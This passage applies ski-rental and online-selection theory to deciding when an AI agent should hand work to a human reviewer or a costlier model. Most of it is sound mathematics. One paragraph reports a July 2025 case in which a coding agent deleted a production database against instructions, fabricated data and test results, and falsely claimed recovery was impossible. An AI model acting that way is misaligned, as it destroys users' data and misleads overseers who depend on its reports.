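Karlin, Manasse and colleagues found the same density in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, for a computer process waiting for a lock held by another process. The waiting process can keep checking the lock, which uses more processor time the longer it waits, or stop and use a fixed amount of processor time to be restarted later. They also proved that no strategy can guarantee a competitive ratio below 2 against an opponent who can see when the process stops checking and then release the lock.

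Their formula for whole steps gives 1.694 at *B* = 4, not 1.463, because their policies always incur the charge for a step before switching and so can incur *B* just as the task ends. As *B* grows, both figures approach 1.582, the first from above and the second from below.

### Why no policy can beat 1.582

The hard distribution of task lengths used to apply Yao's principle here is the exponential distribution with mean *B*. Under it, a running task is equally likely to end in the next moment however long it has already run. The expected future cost of carrying on is therefore always *B*, the same as the cost of handing over, so no waiting time is better on average than any other.

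In units of *B*, a policy that hands over at time *a* has an expected running cost of 1 − e^(−*a*). The task lasts long enough for the hand-over with probability e^(−*a*), which adds an expected hand-over cost of e^(−*a*). The total expected cost is 1 for every *a*, and it is also 1 for a policy that never hands over.

If a planner knows the task's length, its loss is the smaller of the length and *B*, which averages *B*(1 − 1/e), or about 0.632*B*. Dividing *B* by this average gives a ratio of expectations of e/(e − 1), so by the argument in the previous section, no randomized policy can have a lower competitive ratio. The ratio is the same for a long series of such tasks, each drawn independently, so allowing an additive constant in the guarantee would not lower this bound.

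Singla (2022) gives the same proof in *Hardness*, with time measured in whole steps. After each step, the task ends with probability 1/*B*. Every policy again costs *B* on average, and the optimum averages *B*[1 − (1 − 1/*B*)^*B*]. When *B* is 4, the optimum averages about 2.73 and the ratio 4/2.73 is about 1.463, so the random policy for the dispute is also the best possible.

| Hand-over cost, in steps | Best deterministic ratio | Best randomized ratio |
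|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.463 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.535 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.577 |
| no limit | approaches 2 | approaches 1.582 |

Exponential task lengths are still standard in such proofs. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (2026) uses a task that either stops at a cutoff or continues for an exponentially distributed time, and proves that the best randomized ratio for its variant is about 1.438.

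### What records of past tasks can add

A shop that has handled thousands of disputes knows roughly how long they last. If the next dispute's length comes from the same distribution, Karlin and colleagues show that some fixed waiting time has an expected cost of at most e/(e − 1) times the expected optimum. This follows from the averaging argument behind Yao's principle, because the random policy meets that bound for every dispute length.

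The bound is often far too pessimistic. Suppose 90 percent of disputes end after one exchange and the other 10 percent last for fifty. Handing over the rest after the first exchange costs $1.40 per dispute on average, compared with an optimum of $1.30. The rule that waits for three exchanges costs $1.60, the random policy costs about $1.90, and never handing over costs $5.90.

Waiting makes sense here because a dispute that continues past the first exchange will almost certainly be long. Without such a pattern, there is no reason to wait. If tasks end at a constant rate, the best policy is to never hand over when their average cost is below *B*, and to hand over at once when it is above *B*. Kesselheim finds a similar result for a skier who stays a known number of days, each of which is independently fit for skiing with a known probability. The best rule is to buy on the first skiing day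 or not at all, whereas the competitive rule always rents for a while first.

Records can also be out of date. Karlin and colleagues consider an extreme case, a policy that remembers only the last task. If that task would have cost less than *B* without a hand-over, the policy lets the current task run until its cost reaches *B* before handing over. Otherwise it hands over immediately. Over a series of tasks, this policy has a ratio of at most 3, even against the stronger opponent who watches the policy. In the first case, the policy follows the ordinary rule, which has a ratio of 2. In the second, the new task costs *B*, but the optimal cost of the previous task was already at least *B*, so the immediate hand-over adds at most 1 to the ratio. A policy can make better use of forecasts for a particular task, but it loses some robustness, and that loss needs its own analysis.

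### Uneven errors and an uncertain hand-over cost

A constant cost per step may seem the least realistic assumption, because an agent's mistakes appear to come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then misread the confusing result. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent errors help predict later ones. They used data from 163 coding-agent sessions and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals. On both datasets, a model that used the history of errors predicted new ones better than a matched model that did not. The evidence from the coding sessions is thin, because the test set had only 52 errors and the labels were provisional.

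However, the guarantee still holds when errors cluster if the policy measures a task's progress by accumulated cost instead of by steps. A burst of errors then counts as faster progress. The optimum is still the smaller of *B* and the total cost, and both proofs still hold as long as each step costs little compared with *B*. If a single step that costs *J* takes the deterministic policy past its threshold, the policy's ratio can be as high as 2 + *J*/*B*. Irreversible mistakes are the extreme case and need different methods.

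The policy needs a count of the costs as they arise. Yan and colleagues assume that a supervisor sees each incident promptly, and note that delays would let errors build up before anyone took over. They also describe a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier fabricated data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A hand-over rule that relied on that agent's own reports would have started with a cost count that was far too low.

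The hand-over cost, *B*, is no easier to estimate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one human. Each question uses attention that another agent may need, so *B* depends on what the other agents are doing. A simple calculation shows that if the deterministic policy uses an estimate that is twice or half the true *B*, its ratio rises from 2 to 3. The random policy's ratio rises to 2.16 if the estimate is twice the true value and to 2.58 if it is half. A designer who can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low therefore has some reason to prefer a higher one, at least when using the random policy.

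### When a human cannot remove all the cost

A clerk who takes over a dispute still has to write replies and may make mistakes. Suppose each step after the hand-over costs *r* instead of nothing, where *r* is between 0 and 1. If the clerk's exchanges cost 50 cents each, *r* is 0.5.

One way to handle this is to split the cost of each step. Every step costs at least *r*, whoever does it, so handing over can save only the remaining 1 − *r*. The avoidable part is an ordinary ski-rental problem that breaks even after *B*/(1 − *r*) steps. For the dispute, this moves the break-even point from four exchanges to eight.

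Lotker and colleagues apply the usual random policy to the avoidable part and then add the unavoidable part back to both sides. If OPT′ is the optimum for the avoidable part alone, a task of *t* steps has a ratio of at most

[*rt* + e/(e − 1) × OPT′]/(*rt* + OPT′) = 1 + 1/(e − 1) × OPT′/(*rt* + OPT′).

Up to the break-even point, OPT′ is (1 − *r*)*t*, so the last fraction equals 1 − *r*. After that point the fraction falls, because OPT′ stays at *B* while *rt* keeps growing. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + (1 − *r*)/(e − 1), which is 1.291 when *r* is 0.5.

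That policy is good but not optimal. The exact answer comes from the BahnCard problem, named after a German rail pass. *On the Multi-Kind BahnCard Problem* (Timm and Storandt, 2020) describes a version of the pass that costs €255 and halves the price of every ticket for a year. Buying it is like handing over to a clerk who halves the cost of each step. The best deterministic ratio is 2 − *r*, and the best randomized one is e/(e − 1 + *r*), with matching lower bounds for both. For the half-price card, *r* = 0.5 and the ratios are 1.5 and about 1.225. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) credits both policies to Fleischer, who analysed the randomized one for a card that never expires.

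The deterministic policy waits until the break-even point, *B*/(1 − *r*), and then hands over the task. If the task ends just afterwards, the policy's total loss is *B*/(1 − *r*) + *B*, while the optimum is *B*/(1 − *r*), so the ratio is 2 − *r*.

The randomized policy improves on the splitting method by sometimes leaving the whole task to the agent. It does this with probability *r*/(e − 1 + *r*), and otherwise follows the ordinary random rule for the avoidable cost. For a task that ends before the break-even point, the ordinary rule has an expected cost of *t*(e − *r*)/(e − 1), and never handing over costs *t*. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives *t* × e/(e − 1 + *r*). Past the break-even point, the same weighting gives (*rt* + *B*) × e/(e − 1 + *r*). In both cases the expected cost is e/(e − 1 + *r*) times the optimum.

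| Cost per step after hand-over | Best deterministic ratio | Ratio from splitting the cost | Best randomized ratio | Chance of never handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.582 | 1.582 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.436 | 1.381 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.291 | 1.225 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.145 | 1.101 | 30% |

Leaving nearly a quarter of disputes with the agent for good is a limited risk if the clerk's exchanges cost half as much as the agent's. Never handing over then costs at most twice the optimum, and it saves the hand-over cost on all the disputes that turn out to be short. When a human removes all the cost, the risk has no upper limit, so the best policy always hands over a dispute that lasts long enough. A designer should be confident that *r* is constant before relying on this policy, because if the agent could start doing much more damage late in a task, some of the disputes left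 with it would become very expensive.

The lower bound here also follows from the exponential distribution, with its mean increased to *B*/(1 − *r*). Handing over at any moment then saves *B* on average, which equals the cost of handing over, so every policy has an expected cost of *B*/(1 − *r*). The optimum has an expected cost of *rB*/(1 − *r*) + *B*(1 − 1/e), and the ratio of the first cost to the second is e/(e − 1 + *r*).

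The ratios in the table fall as *r* approaches 1 because even a planner with perfect foresight can then save almost nothing, so there is less room for the policy to do worse. They do not mean that a less effective clerk is better for the shop.

Researchers have solved several more general versions. Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz treat the reduced-rent problem in *Ski rental with two general options* (2008), and *Non-additive two-option ski rental* (2015) finds the best ratios when switching has a separate cost. With more than two options, such as several levels of review, the policy must also decide which one to switch to. Patt-Shamir (2023), in *Non-Linear Ski Rental*, allows both options' running costs to be functions of the task's duration. That would suit a clerk who is slow at first and speeds up after learning the case. In that setting, the agent's accumulated cost is no longer enough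 to measure progress.

A real BahnCard expires after a year, so it can model a temporary takeover in which the clerk handles the dispute for a fixed period, then the agent resumes and may later call the clerk again at full price. *Dynamic TCP Acknowledgment and Other Stories about e/(e − 1)* (Karlin, Kenyon and Randall, 2003) gave the first optimal randomized algorithm for this version, with the same ratio as for a card that never expires. Yan and colleagues let control pass back and forth at any time, with a cost for each switch. In their simulations, a policy that learned from the history of errors did better than either the human-directed or the autonomous mode alone, but they give no bound on its worst case.

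## What changes when there are several levels of review?

So far we have assumed that the AI system can defer to only one person. Many systems escalate through several levels, for example from a small language model to a larger one, then to a junior reviewer and then to a senior one. In the simplest models, each level costs more to bring in than the one below it but less per step afterwards.

Computer scientists call the problem of moving between such levels multislope ski rental. Level *i* has an entry fee *b*ᵢ and a running cost *r*ᵢ, so a task of *t* steps handled entirely at that level costs *b*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ*t*. The planner knows *t* and starts at the level with the smallest total. The published theorems are about leases and devices with several sleep modes. Applying them to review requires the same assumptions as a single hand-over, plus advance knowledge of every level's entry fee and running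 cost.

Suppose the shop's agent costs $1 per exchange. A junior clerk costs $3 to bring in and 40 cents per exchange, and a senior clerk costs $9 to bring in and nothing afterwards. The planner leaves disputes of up to five exchanges to the agent, gives those of up to fifteen to the junior clerk, and sends longer ones straight to the senior clerk.

### When the fees add up

If the senior clerk can work from the junior clerk's notes, moving up might cost only the $6 difference between their fees. Lotker and colleagues call such fees additive, and they split the problem into a separate two-level problem for each step up. The shop must decide when to pay $3 to save 60 cents per exchange, and when to pay another $6 to save the remaining 40 cents. The first payment breaks even at five exchanges and the second at fifteen.

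The planner's cost splits in the same way. In a dispute of ten exchanges, the planner pays the $3 fee in the first problem and ten times 40 cents, or $4, in the second. The total is $7, the same as the junior clerk would cost.

Each two-level problem has its own random rule, with the usual ratio of e/(e − 1). The costs add, so following both rules gives the same ratio for the whole dispute. Two separate random draws could call the senior clerk before the junior one, so the policy uses a single random number *U* between 0 and 1 for both. It moves up to level *i* at time

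*t*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ × ln(1 + (e − 1)*U*),

where *s*ᵢ is the break-even point for that step. If *U* is 0.5, the junior clerk takes over after about 3.1 exchanges and the senior clerk after 9.3.

No policy can guarantee a lower ratio for all additive fees, because a single hand-over is a special case. For a particular set of fees, the best ratio may be lower, and Lotker and colleagues give an algorithm that finds it. The algorithm tries a ratio *c* and, as with a single hand-over, keeps the policy's expected spending at *c* times the planner's. The policy spends whatever is left after running costs on raising the probability of being at the next level up. If the probability of being at a cost-free top level cannot reach 1 by the last break-even point, *c* is too low. For the shop's three levels, this gives a ratio of about 1.540.

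*A Better bound of randomized algorithms for the multislope ski-rental problem* (Hu and Xu, 2017) proves a ratio of at most e/(e − 1 + *r*) when even the top level has a running cost. Here *r* is the top level's running cost divided by the bottom level's. The same formula applies to a single hand-over to a clerk who cannot remove all the cost, so levels in between do not worsen the guarantee.

An extra level can help even when the planner has no use for it. *Analysis of the Best Possible Competitive Ratio for Multislope Ski Rental* (Kitano, Fujiwara and Fujito, 2011) finds the fees that most favour a deterministic policy. For the earlier dispute with a $4 hand-over, the ideal middle level costs $1.60 to start and 60 cents per exchange. The policy moves to it after two exchanges and pays the remaining $2.40 for the clerk after four. Right after each payment, it has spent 1.8 times the planner's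 cost, compared with 2 times for the usual rule when time runs continuously. The middle level is never cheaper for the planner than the better of the other two, but it lets the policy commit part of the money early.

Splitting the work can have a similar effect. *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (Hu, Luo and Xu, 2026) studies skiers who need two pairs of skis. In the shop, this corresponds to a dispute with two equally costly parts, such as a refund and a replacement parcel, which the agent can hand over separately. Under the best deterministic policy, the agent hands over one part at 0.618 of the break-even time and the other at the break-even time. The policy's ratio is (5 + √5)/4, about 1.81.

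### When every move costs the full fee

If the senior clerk has to reread the whole dispute, the fee is $9 no matter who handled it before. The splitting argument then fails, because the $3 spent on the junior clerk no longer counts towards the senior clerk's fee.

For this case, Lotker and colleagues use a growing budget. At each stage the policy chooses the best level for a task whose optimum equals the budget. It stays there until the actual task has lasted as long as that one, then multiplies the budget by a fixed factor and chooses again. No stage exceeds its budget. If the budget doubles each time, the budgets sum to less than twice the last one, which is at most twice the optimum, so the ratio is at most 4.

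An opponent who knows the budgets can end the task just after an increase. Choosing the first budget at random prevents this and lowers the ratio to *α*/ln *α*, where *α* is the growth factor. Doubling the budget each time gives a ratio of 2.89, while the best growth factor, e, gives a ratio of e, about 2.72.

*Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* lists this ratio as optimal, but Lotker and colleagues prove optimality only for additive fees. *On Optimal Consistency-Robustness Trade-Off for Learning-Augmented Multi-Option Ski Rental* (2023) reports matching lower bounds of 4 for deterministic policies and e for randomized ones, but for a related problem in which each option is a pass covering a fixed period. *Randomized strategies for non-additive 3-slope ski rental* says that finding the best randomized policy for a given set of non-additive fees is an open question, and makes progress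 on it for three levels.

For deterministic policies, researchers know more about the effect of adding levels. The table combines the results of Kitano and colleagues with the lower bounds that Fujiwara, Konno and Fujito (2014) prove for five or more levels in *Analysis of Lower Bounds for the Multislope Ski-Rental Problem*. The top level always removes all further cost.

| Number of levels | Best ratio, most favourable fees | Best ratio, least favourable fees |
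|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 1.69 | at least 2.95 |
| 7 | 1.66 | at least 3.18 |
| no limit | approaches 1.58 | between 3.62 and 4 |

The most favourable fees are additive, while under the least favourable fees found for three and four levels, every move incurs the full fee. An organisation that wants several levels of review therefore has a good reason to have each level leave notes that the next can use.

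### When the next level may fail too

In the rental models, moving up a level always lowers the running cost. This isn't guaranteed in a system that answers questions, because the next model may fail on the same question.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested escalation among eight language models on five benchmarks, using nine scores for deciding when to escalate. Escalating between two models raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 percentage points.

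Tests with simulated confidence scores suggested that shared difficulty was the reason. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when an accurate score tracked only the current model's mistakes, but the gains did not last when an equally accurate score also tracked how hard the question was for every model. All these results are averages for language models, and a human reviewer might fail on different questions.

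### The Escalator policy

Bu and colleagues include shared difficulty in a worst-case model. Their system, OSCAR, turns a plain-language business problem into an optimization program, and a simulator checks whether each attempt improves on the best one so far. The Escalator policy decides which language model to try next and when to stop.

The task, which may be impossible, has a hidden difficulty that stays the same. The policy is given each model's price and its chance of success at each level of difficulty, but not the probability of each level. Given the difficulty, attempts succeed or fail independently. The loss is the total price of the attempts, plus a fixed penalty if the search ends without success. The benchmark is given the difficulty. It runs the model with the lowest expected cost per success until it succeeds, or gives up immediately if that expected cost exceeds the penalty.

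Suppose a small model succeeds with probability 0.6 on easy tasks and 0.05 on hard ones, and a large model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. To compare them, the policy must calculate how many attempts by the small model give the same chance of success as one by the large model. Probabilities of failure multiply, so their logarithms add, and an attempt with success probability *q* contributes −ln(1 − *q*).

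| | Small model | Large model | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.916 | 2.303 | 2.51 |
| Hard task | 0.051 | 0.693 | 13.51 |

The policy must use one exchange rate for both difficulties. The best compromise is √(2.51 × 13.51), about 5.83, which is too high by a factor of 2.32 for one difficulty and too low by the same factor for the other. This factor, *κ* (kappa), measures how much the models' relative strength changes with difficulty. It equals 1 when a single exchange rate is exactly right, and it does not depend on prices.

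Bu and colleagues then compute the schedule as follows:

1. Give the cheapest model a score of 1 per attempt and the others their exchange rates, here 5.83 for the large model.
2. Set spending allowances of 2, 4, 8 and so on times the cheapest model's price, stopping before they exceed the penalty.
3. For each allowance *B*, compute each model's reach, *s*(*B*/*p* − 1), where *s* is its score and *p* its price.
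4. Choose the model with the largest reach, and schedule enough attempts to bring the total score up to that reach.

The policy follows this schedule until an attempt succeeds or the schedule runs out. If the small model costs 1 cent per attempt, the large one 5 cents and failure 100 cents, the schedule is:

| Allowance | Small model's reach | Large model's reach | Attempts added |
|---|---|---|---|
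| 2 cents | 1 | below 0 | 1 small |
| 4 cents | 3 | below 0 | 2 small |
| 8 cents | 7 | 3.5 | 4 small |
| 16 cents | 15 | 12.8 | 8 small |
| 32 cents | 31 | 31.5 | 3 large |
| 64 cents | 63 | 68.8 | 7 large |

Bu and colleagues prove that the schedule never moves back to a cheaper model. A larger allowance favours models with higher scores, and a higher-scoring model that cost no more would already have been the better choice.

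They also prove that the policy's competitive ratio against their benchmark is below 5.2*κ*. For these two models, the bound is about 12, and a sharper form of the theorem gives about 9.3. The doubling allowances contribute a factor of 4, for the same reason the doubling budgets did. The rest of the bound comes from using one exchange rate for every difficulty and from having to buy whole attempts.

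At the prices above, the policy does much better than its bound. Its expected loss on an easy task is 1.7 cents, almost the same as the benchmark's. The loss is 15.4 cents on a hard task, compared with 10 for the benchmark, and 165 cents on an impossible one, compared with 100, so the worst ratio is 1.65. The theorem has to cover every combination of prices and penalty. Bu and colleagues do not prove a lower bound that would show how much of the gap is avoidable.

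A stronger result holds for a simpler case, with two models, two difficulties and known odds of each. The best plan is then to try the cheaper model some number of times before switching permanently to the more expensive one. This result requires the more expensive model to be at least as capable on both difficulties, and it excludes the case where that model is better value on easy tasks and worse value on hard ones.

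### What the experiments tested

In their experiments, Bu and colleagues moved only to costlier models, but they did not use the theorem's schedule. They set the number of attempts directly, without estimating success chances. They tested four pairings of a reviewer and a rewriter, using two small language models, Qwen3.5-Flash and Qwen3.6-Flash. The experiments did not include deferral to a human.

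On five optimization problems, single attempts by the two models were correct 29 and 48 percent of the time on average. With one attempt per combination, OSCAR was correct in 95 to 100 percent of runs on four problems and 72 percent on the fifth, a vehicle-routing problem. Allowing three attempts for each of the two most expensive combinations raised that 72 percent to 95 percent. The simulator determined during each run whether an attempt was an improvement, and the benchmark's own checker graded the final answer.

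Some of the gain came from having a simulator at all. Bu and colleagues estimated the cost of matching OSCAR's accuracy by drawing fresh attempts and using the simulator to pick the best. The estimate was 1.6 to 3.3 times OSCAR's cost on the three hardest problems, and about the same or less on the other two.

Their preliminary tests also cast doubt on the assumption that attempts are independent. Runs that reached the best answer usually did so within three to five revisions, and the others seldom reached it even with thirty. Later revisions often changed only comments or variable names. The small model's fifteen attempts in the schedule above might therefore help much less than the calculation assumes.

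### Putting a human at the top

A human reviewer could be the last and most expensive option, but for the theorem to apply, the shop would have to measure the reviewer's chance of success at each difficulty and know the full cost of each review in advance. The reviewer would have to be available as often as the schedule required. A second review would also have to succeed or fail independently of the first, which is doubtful if the same person looks at the same case again.

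The bound would also change. Suppose the reviewer succeeds on 95 percent of easy tasks and 90 percent of hard ones. One review is then worth about 3.3 attempts by the small model on an easy task but 45 on a hard one. This raises *κ* to 3.7 and the sharper bound from 9.3 to 14.8. The bound rises because the benchmark can call the same reviewer and so becomes harder to match, not because the reviewer makes the system worse.

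The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the system can check, at no extra cost, whether an attempt succeeded. OSCAR uses its simulator to do this, but in a refund dispute the clerk's judgement may be the only check. If the agent wrongly classifies a dispute as settled, the policy stops and the clerk never sees it.

*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system with humans at the top. It passes questions from a base model to a larger model and then to human experts, using confidence scores instead of a check on the answer. The system did better than a single model on three sets of test questions but not on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The paper leaves open whether any theoretical guarantee can justify such a cascade.

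## How should a limited number of reviews be spent?

The Escalator policy can use the next level as often as its schedule requires. But a clerk may have time for only one more review before the shop closes. In that case, sending the clerk a refund request leaves every later one to the agent.

Suppose the agent can now see the stake of each request when it arrives. Stakes range from *L* = $1 to *U* = $1,024, the clerk always decides correctly, and the agent must either send a request to the clerk at once or settle it alone. The aim is to catch as much harm as possible. A planner with one review would use it on the day's highest stake, so the competitive ratio is that stake divided by the expected stake the policy catches.

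The theorems for this problem are about a seller with limited stock who posts a price. Each arriving buyer accepts if the item is worth at least that much to them, and the goal is to get the items to the buyers who value them most. We can apply these results to reviews by treating a buyer's valuation as a stake, a sale as a review, and the price as a threshold, the lowest stake that the agent will send to the clerk. This assumes that a review removes the whole stake and that the last review of the day is as good as the first, which may not be true if the clerk gets tired.

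### What a fixed threshold can guarantee

No deterministic policy can guarantee a ratio better than *U*/*L*, which is 1,024 here. Suppose an opponent begins with a $1 request. If the policy doesn't review it, the opponent sends nothing more, and the policy has caught nothing while the planner caught $1. Any deterministic policy with a finite ratio must therefore review the first $1 request, and the opponent can then send a $1,024 request that the policy can no longer review.

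The guarantee improves if a leftover review can always be used. Suppose the shop keeps some routine $1 requests that can wait until closing time, so that an unused review still catches $1. A good threshold is then the geometric mean of the lowest and highest stakes, √(*LU*), which is $32. If some stake reaches $32, the policy catches at least $32 and the planner at most $1,024. If none does, the policy catches $1 and the planner less than $32. Either way, the ratio is at most √(*U*/*L*), or 32.

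No deterministic policy can do better, because an opponent can open with a $32 request, then send a $1,024 request if the policy reviews the first one and nothing if it doesn't. The rule comes from *Optimal Search and One-Way Trading Online Algorithms* (El-Yaniv, Fiat, Karp and colleagues, 2001).

The rule for a leftover review is easy to overlook. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024) states it as a compulsory final sale at the lowest price, but *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) gives the same guarantee without mentioning it. If an unused review is worth nothing, the $32 threshold has no finite ratio, because it catches nothing on a day when every stake is $31.

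### Choosing the threshold at random

Randomizing the threshold helps a lot. The policy draws one threshold before the day begins. Let *α* = 1 + ln(*U*/*L*). The threshold is *L* with probability 1/*α*, and the remaining probability is spread between *L* and *U* with density 1/(*αx*) at each amount *x*, so low thresholds are more likely than high ones.

To check the guarantee, suppose the highest stake of the day is *v*. The policy uses its review whenever the threshold is at most *v*, and then catches at least the threshold. Its expected catch is therefore at least

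*L*/*α* + ∫ₗᵥ *x* × 1/(*αx*) d*x* = *L*/*α* + (*v* − *L*)/*α* = *v*/*α*,

where the integral runs from *L* to *v*. The planner catches *v*, so the ratio is at most 1 + ln(*U*/*L*), about 7.93 for the shop. This holds even when an unused review is worth nothing.

If an unused review still catches *L*, the policy can wait for more. Christianson and colleagues cite an optimal ratio of 1 + *W*((*U*/*L* − 1)/e), where *W* is the Lambert function, the inverse of *w*e^*w*. For the shop, this ratio is about 5.44, and the corresponding threshold is never below $5.44.

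| | Unused review catches nothing | Unused review still catches $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic ratio | 1,024 | 32 |
| Best randomized ratio | 7.93 | 5.44 |

The figures 32 and 7.93 measure different things, so comparing them does not show that randomizing improves the ratio by a factor of four.

### Rising stakes and Yao's principle

The proof that 7.93 is optimal needs a hard distribution, and a simple version uses coin flips. The first request has a stake of $1. After each request, a fair coin flip determines whether the day ends or another request arrives with twice the stake, up to $1,024.

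A deterministic policy can only choose which amount to wait for, because every day looks the same until it stops. If it waits for $64, it catches $64 with probability 1/64, for an expected catch of $1, and every other choice gives the same. The planner catches the last stake of the day. Each of the ten amounts from $1 to $512 adds 50 cents to the planner's average, and $1,024 adds $1, for a total of $6. Yao's principle, in the ratio-of-expectations form that is valid for benefits, implies that no randomized policy can guarantee a ratio below 6.

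That bound is exact when stakes can only be powers of two. *Static Pricing for Online Selection Problem and its Variants* (Sun, Nekouyan Jazi and colleagues, 2024) gives the best random threshold for any finite list of amounts. Here the threshold is $1 with probability 1/6 and each of the other ten amounts with probability 1/12, which guarantees a ratio of exactly 6.

For stakes anywhere between *L* and *U*, we let them rise in tiny steps and stop at random, so that the peak reaches *x* with probability *L*/*x*. A policy that waits for *x* again expects *x* × *L*/*x* = *L*, whatever *x* it chooses. The planner expects

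*L* + ∫ *L*/*x* d*x* = *L*(1 + ln(*U*/*L*)),

with the integral running from *L* to *U*. The ratio is 1 + ln(*U*/*L*), which matches the random threshold. Sun and colleagues prove the same bound by a different route, which also produces the threshold's distribution, and note that Yao's principle would work too.

Rising stakes are hard to handle because each increase suggests that a worse case may be coming, but if the shop saves a review for it, the day may end before the review is used. Real refund requests probably don't arrive in order of size. The shop's problem is easier if they arrive in random order (the secretary problem) or are drawn from a known distribution (the setting of the prophet inequality).

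### What the random threshold costs

The guarantee depends on *U*, which the shop has to guess, and guessing too low can do much more harm than guessing too high. If the shop sets *U* at $10,240 when no stake exceeds $1,024, its guaranteed ratio worsens only from 7.93 to 10.23. If stakes can reach ten times the assumed *U*, the policy may still catch only *U*/*α* in expectation, so its ratio can be ten times as high, about 79.

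Luck also matters more than it did with a long stream of coin flips, because a single random draw sets the threshold for the whole day. The random threshold catches nothing 87 percent of the time when every request has a stake of $1 and an unused review is worth nothing, and still catches nothing 44 percent of the time when the highest stake is $32.

Christianson and colleagues study designers who care about bad draws. In the version where a leftover review still catches *L*, they replace the expected catch with the average catch over some worst share of the policy's outcomes. If that share is less than half, no random threshold improves on the fixed one at the geometric mean. A shop that makes this decision once, for a very large sum, may reasonably prefer the fixed threshold's ratio of 32 to the random threshold's expected ratio of 5.44.

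### Several reviews

A clerk with time for *k* reviews can use the same random threshold, drawing it once and applying it to every request until the reviews run out. Sun and colleagues prove that this method keeps its ratio of 1 + ln(*U*/*L*) for any *k*.

The proof reduces to the calculation for one review. Let the threshold be *X*. The policy either uses all *k* reviews or reviews every request with a stake of at least *X*. So if *m* of the planner's *k* choices have stakes of at least *X*, the policy makes at least *m* reviews, and each catches at least *X*. We can therefore apply the earlier integral to each of the planner's choices separately and add up the results.

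The ratio doesn't fall as *k* grows, because the opponent can send *k* copies of every stake in the rising sequence. Each review is then worth *L* on average, no matter when the policy uses it.

A deterministic policy, however, can now do better, because it can spend a few reviews early and save the rest. The figures below follow from a formula that Sun and colleagues prove for the best deterministic policy. They assume that *U*/*L* = 1,024 and that unused reviews are worth nothing.

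| Reviews available | Best deterministic ratio | Best randomized ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 7.93 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 7.93 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 7.93 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 7.93 |

With twenty reviews, the deterministic policy spends the first three on the first requests to arrive, whatever their stakes. The fourth requires a stake of at least $1.42, and the minimum rises by about 47 percent with each later review, reaching about $695 for the last. For a shop with twenty reviews a day, this policy is probably better than a randomized one, because its guarantee is only slightly weaker and it avoids the risk of an unlucky random draw.

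Nekouyan, Sun and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas in *Risk-Sensitive Online Selection with Bounded Adaptivity*. Their policy divides the reviews into groups with rising thresholds and uses a single random number to shift every threshold within its own band. They prove that the ratio stays at 1 + ln(*U*/*L*) for any number of threshold changes the designer permits, from none to *k* − 1.

The two policies differ on a day when at least twenty requests arrive and every stake is $1. A policy with one random threshold for all twenty reviews catches $20 with probability 13 percent and otherwise nothing. A policy that gives each review its own threshold and shifts them all using one random number catches either $2 or $3. Both average about $2.52 and have the same competitive ratio.

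### Reviews of different lengths

Some disputes take a clerk five minutes and others take all afternoon. Because the clerk's day is limited, the agent faces something like a knapsack problem: it must decide whether each dispute is worth the time it would take.

If each review takes only a small part of the day, the earlier result holds almost unchanged, except that *L* and *U* now bound the harm prevented per minute of review. *Threshold Policies with Tight Guarantees for Online Selection with Convex Costs* (2023) describes a threshold policy with a ratio of 1 + ln(*U*/*L*) for this case, and a proof using Yao's principle that no online algorithm can do better.

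Long reviews are harder to allocate because accepting one can leave too little time for another. In *The Competitive Ratio of Threshold Policies for Online Unit-density Knapsack Problems*, Ma, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2019) assume that an item's value is proportional to its size. In the shop, a dispute that needs twice as much of the clerk's time would therefore put twice as much money at risk. The goal is then to fill as much of the day as possible, and a threshold is the length of the shortest review that the agent will accept.

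No deterministic policy has a bounded ratio even here, because a very short review may or may not be followed by one that needs the whole day. Ma and colleagues show that a random threshold can guarantee at least 0.432 of the optimum, a competitive ratio of about 2.31. Against a stronger planner, who may cut a review short when the day ends and still get credit for the part completed, the guarantee is 3/7, or about 0.429. With probability 4/7, the policy that achieves this accepts every review that fits. Otherwise, it draws a threshold of up to 3/7 of a day.

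They use Yao's principle to prove that no threshold policy can beat either figure. For 3/7, the hard distribution has only three kinds of day:

- With probability 3/7, a review needing a third of the day arrives, followed by one needing slightly more than two thirds.
- With probability 3/7, many very short reviews arrive that together need slightly more than two thirds of the day, followed by one needing a third.
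- With probability 1/7, a very short review arrives, followed by one needing the whole day.

The stronger planner fills the whole day each time. The table shows what share of the day each fixed threshold fills, ignoring tiny amounts.

| Shortest review accepted | A third, then two thirds | Many short, then a third | One short, then a whole day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3/7 |
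| Up to a third of the day | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Between a third and two thirds | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Longer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/7 |

The proof for 0.432 works the same way, but the planner can no longer cut a review short, so the opponent needs a more varied distribution. Ma and colleagues include days that end with a long review of random length, between about 0.68 of a day and the whole day.

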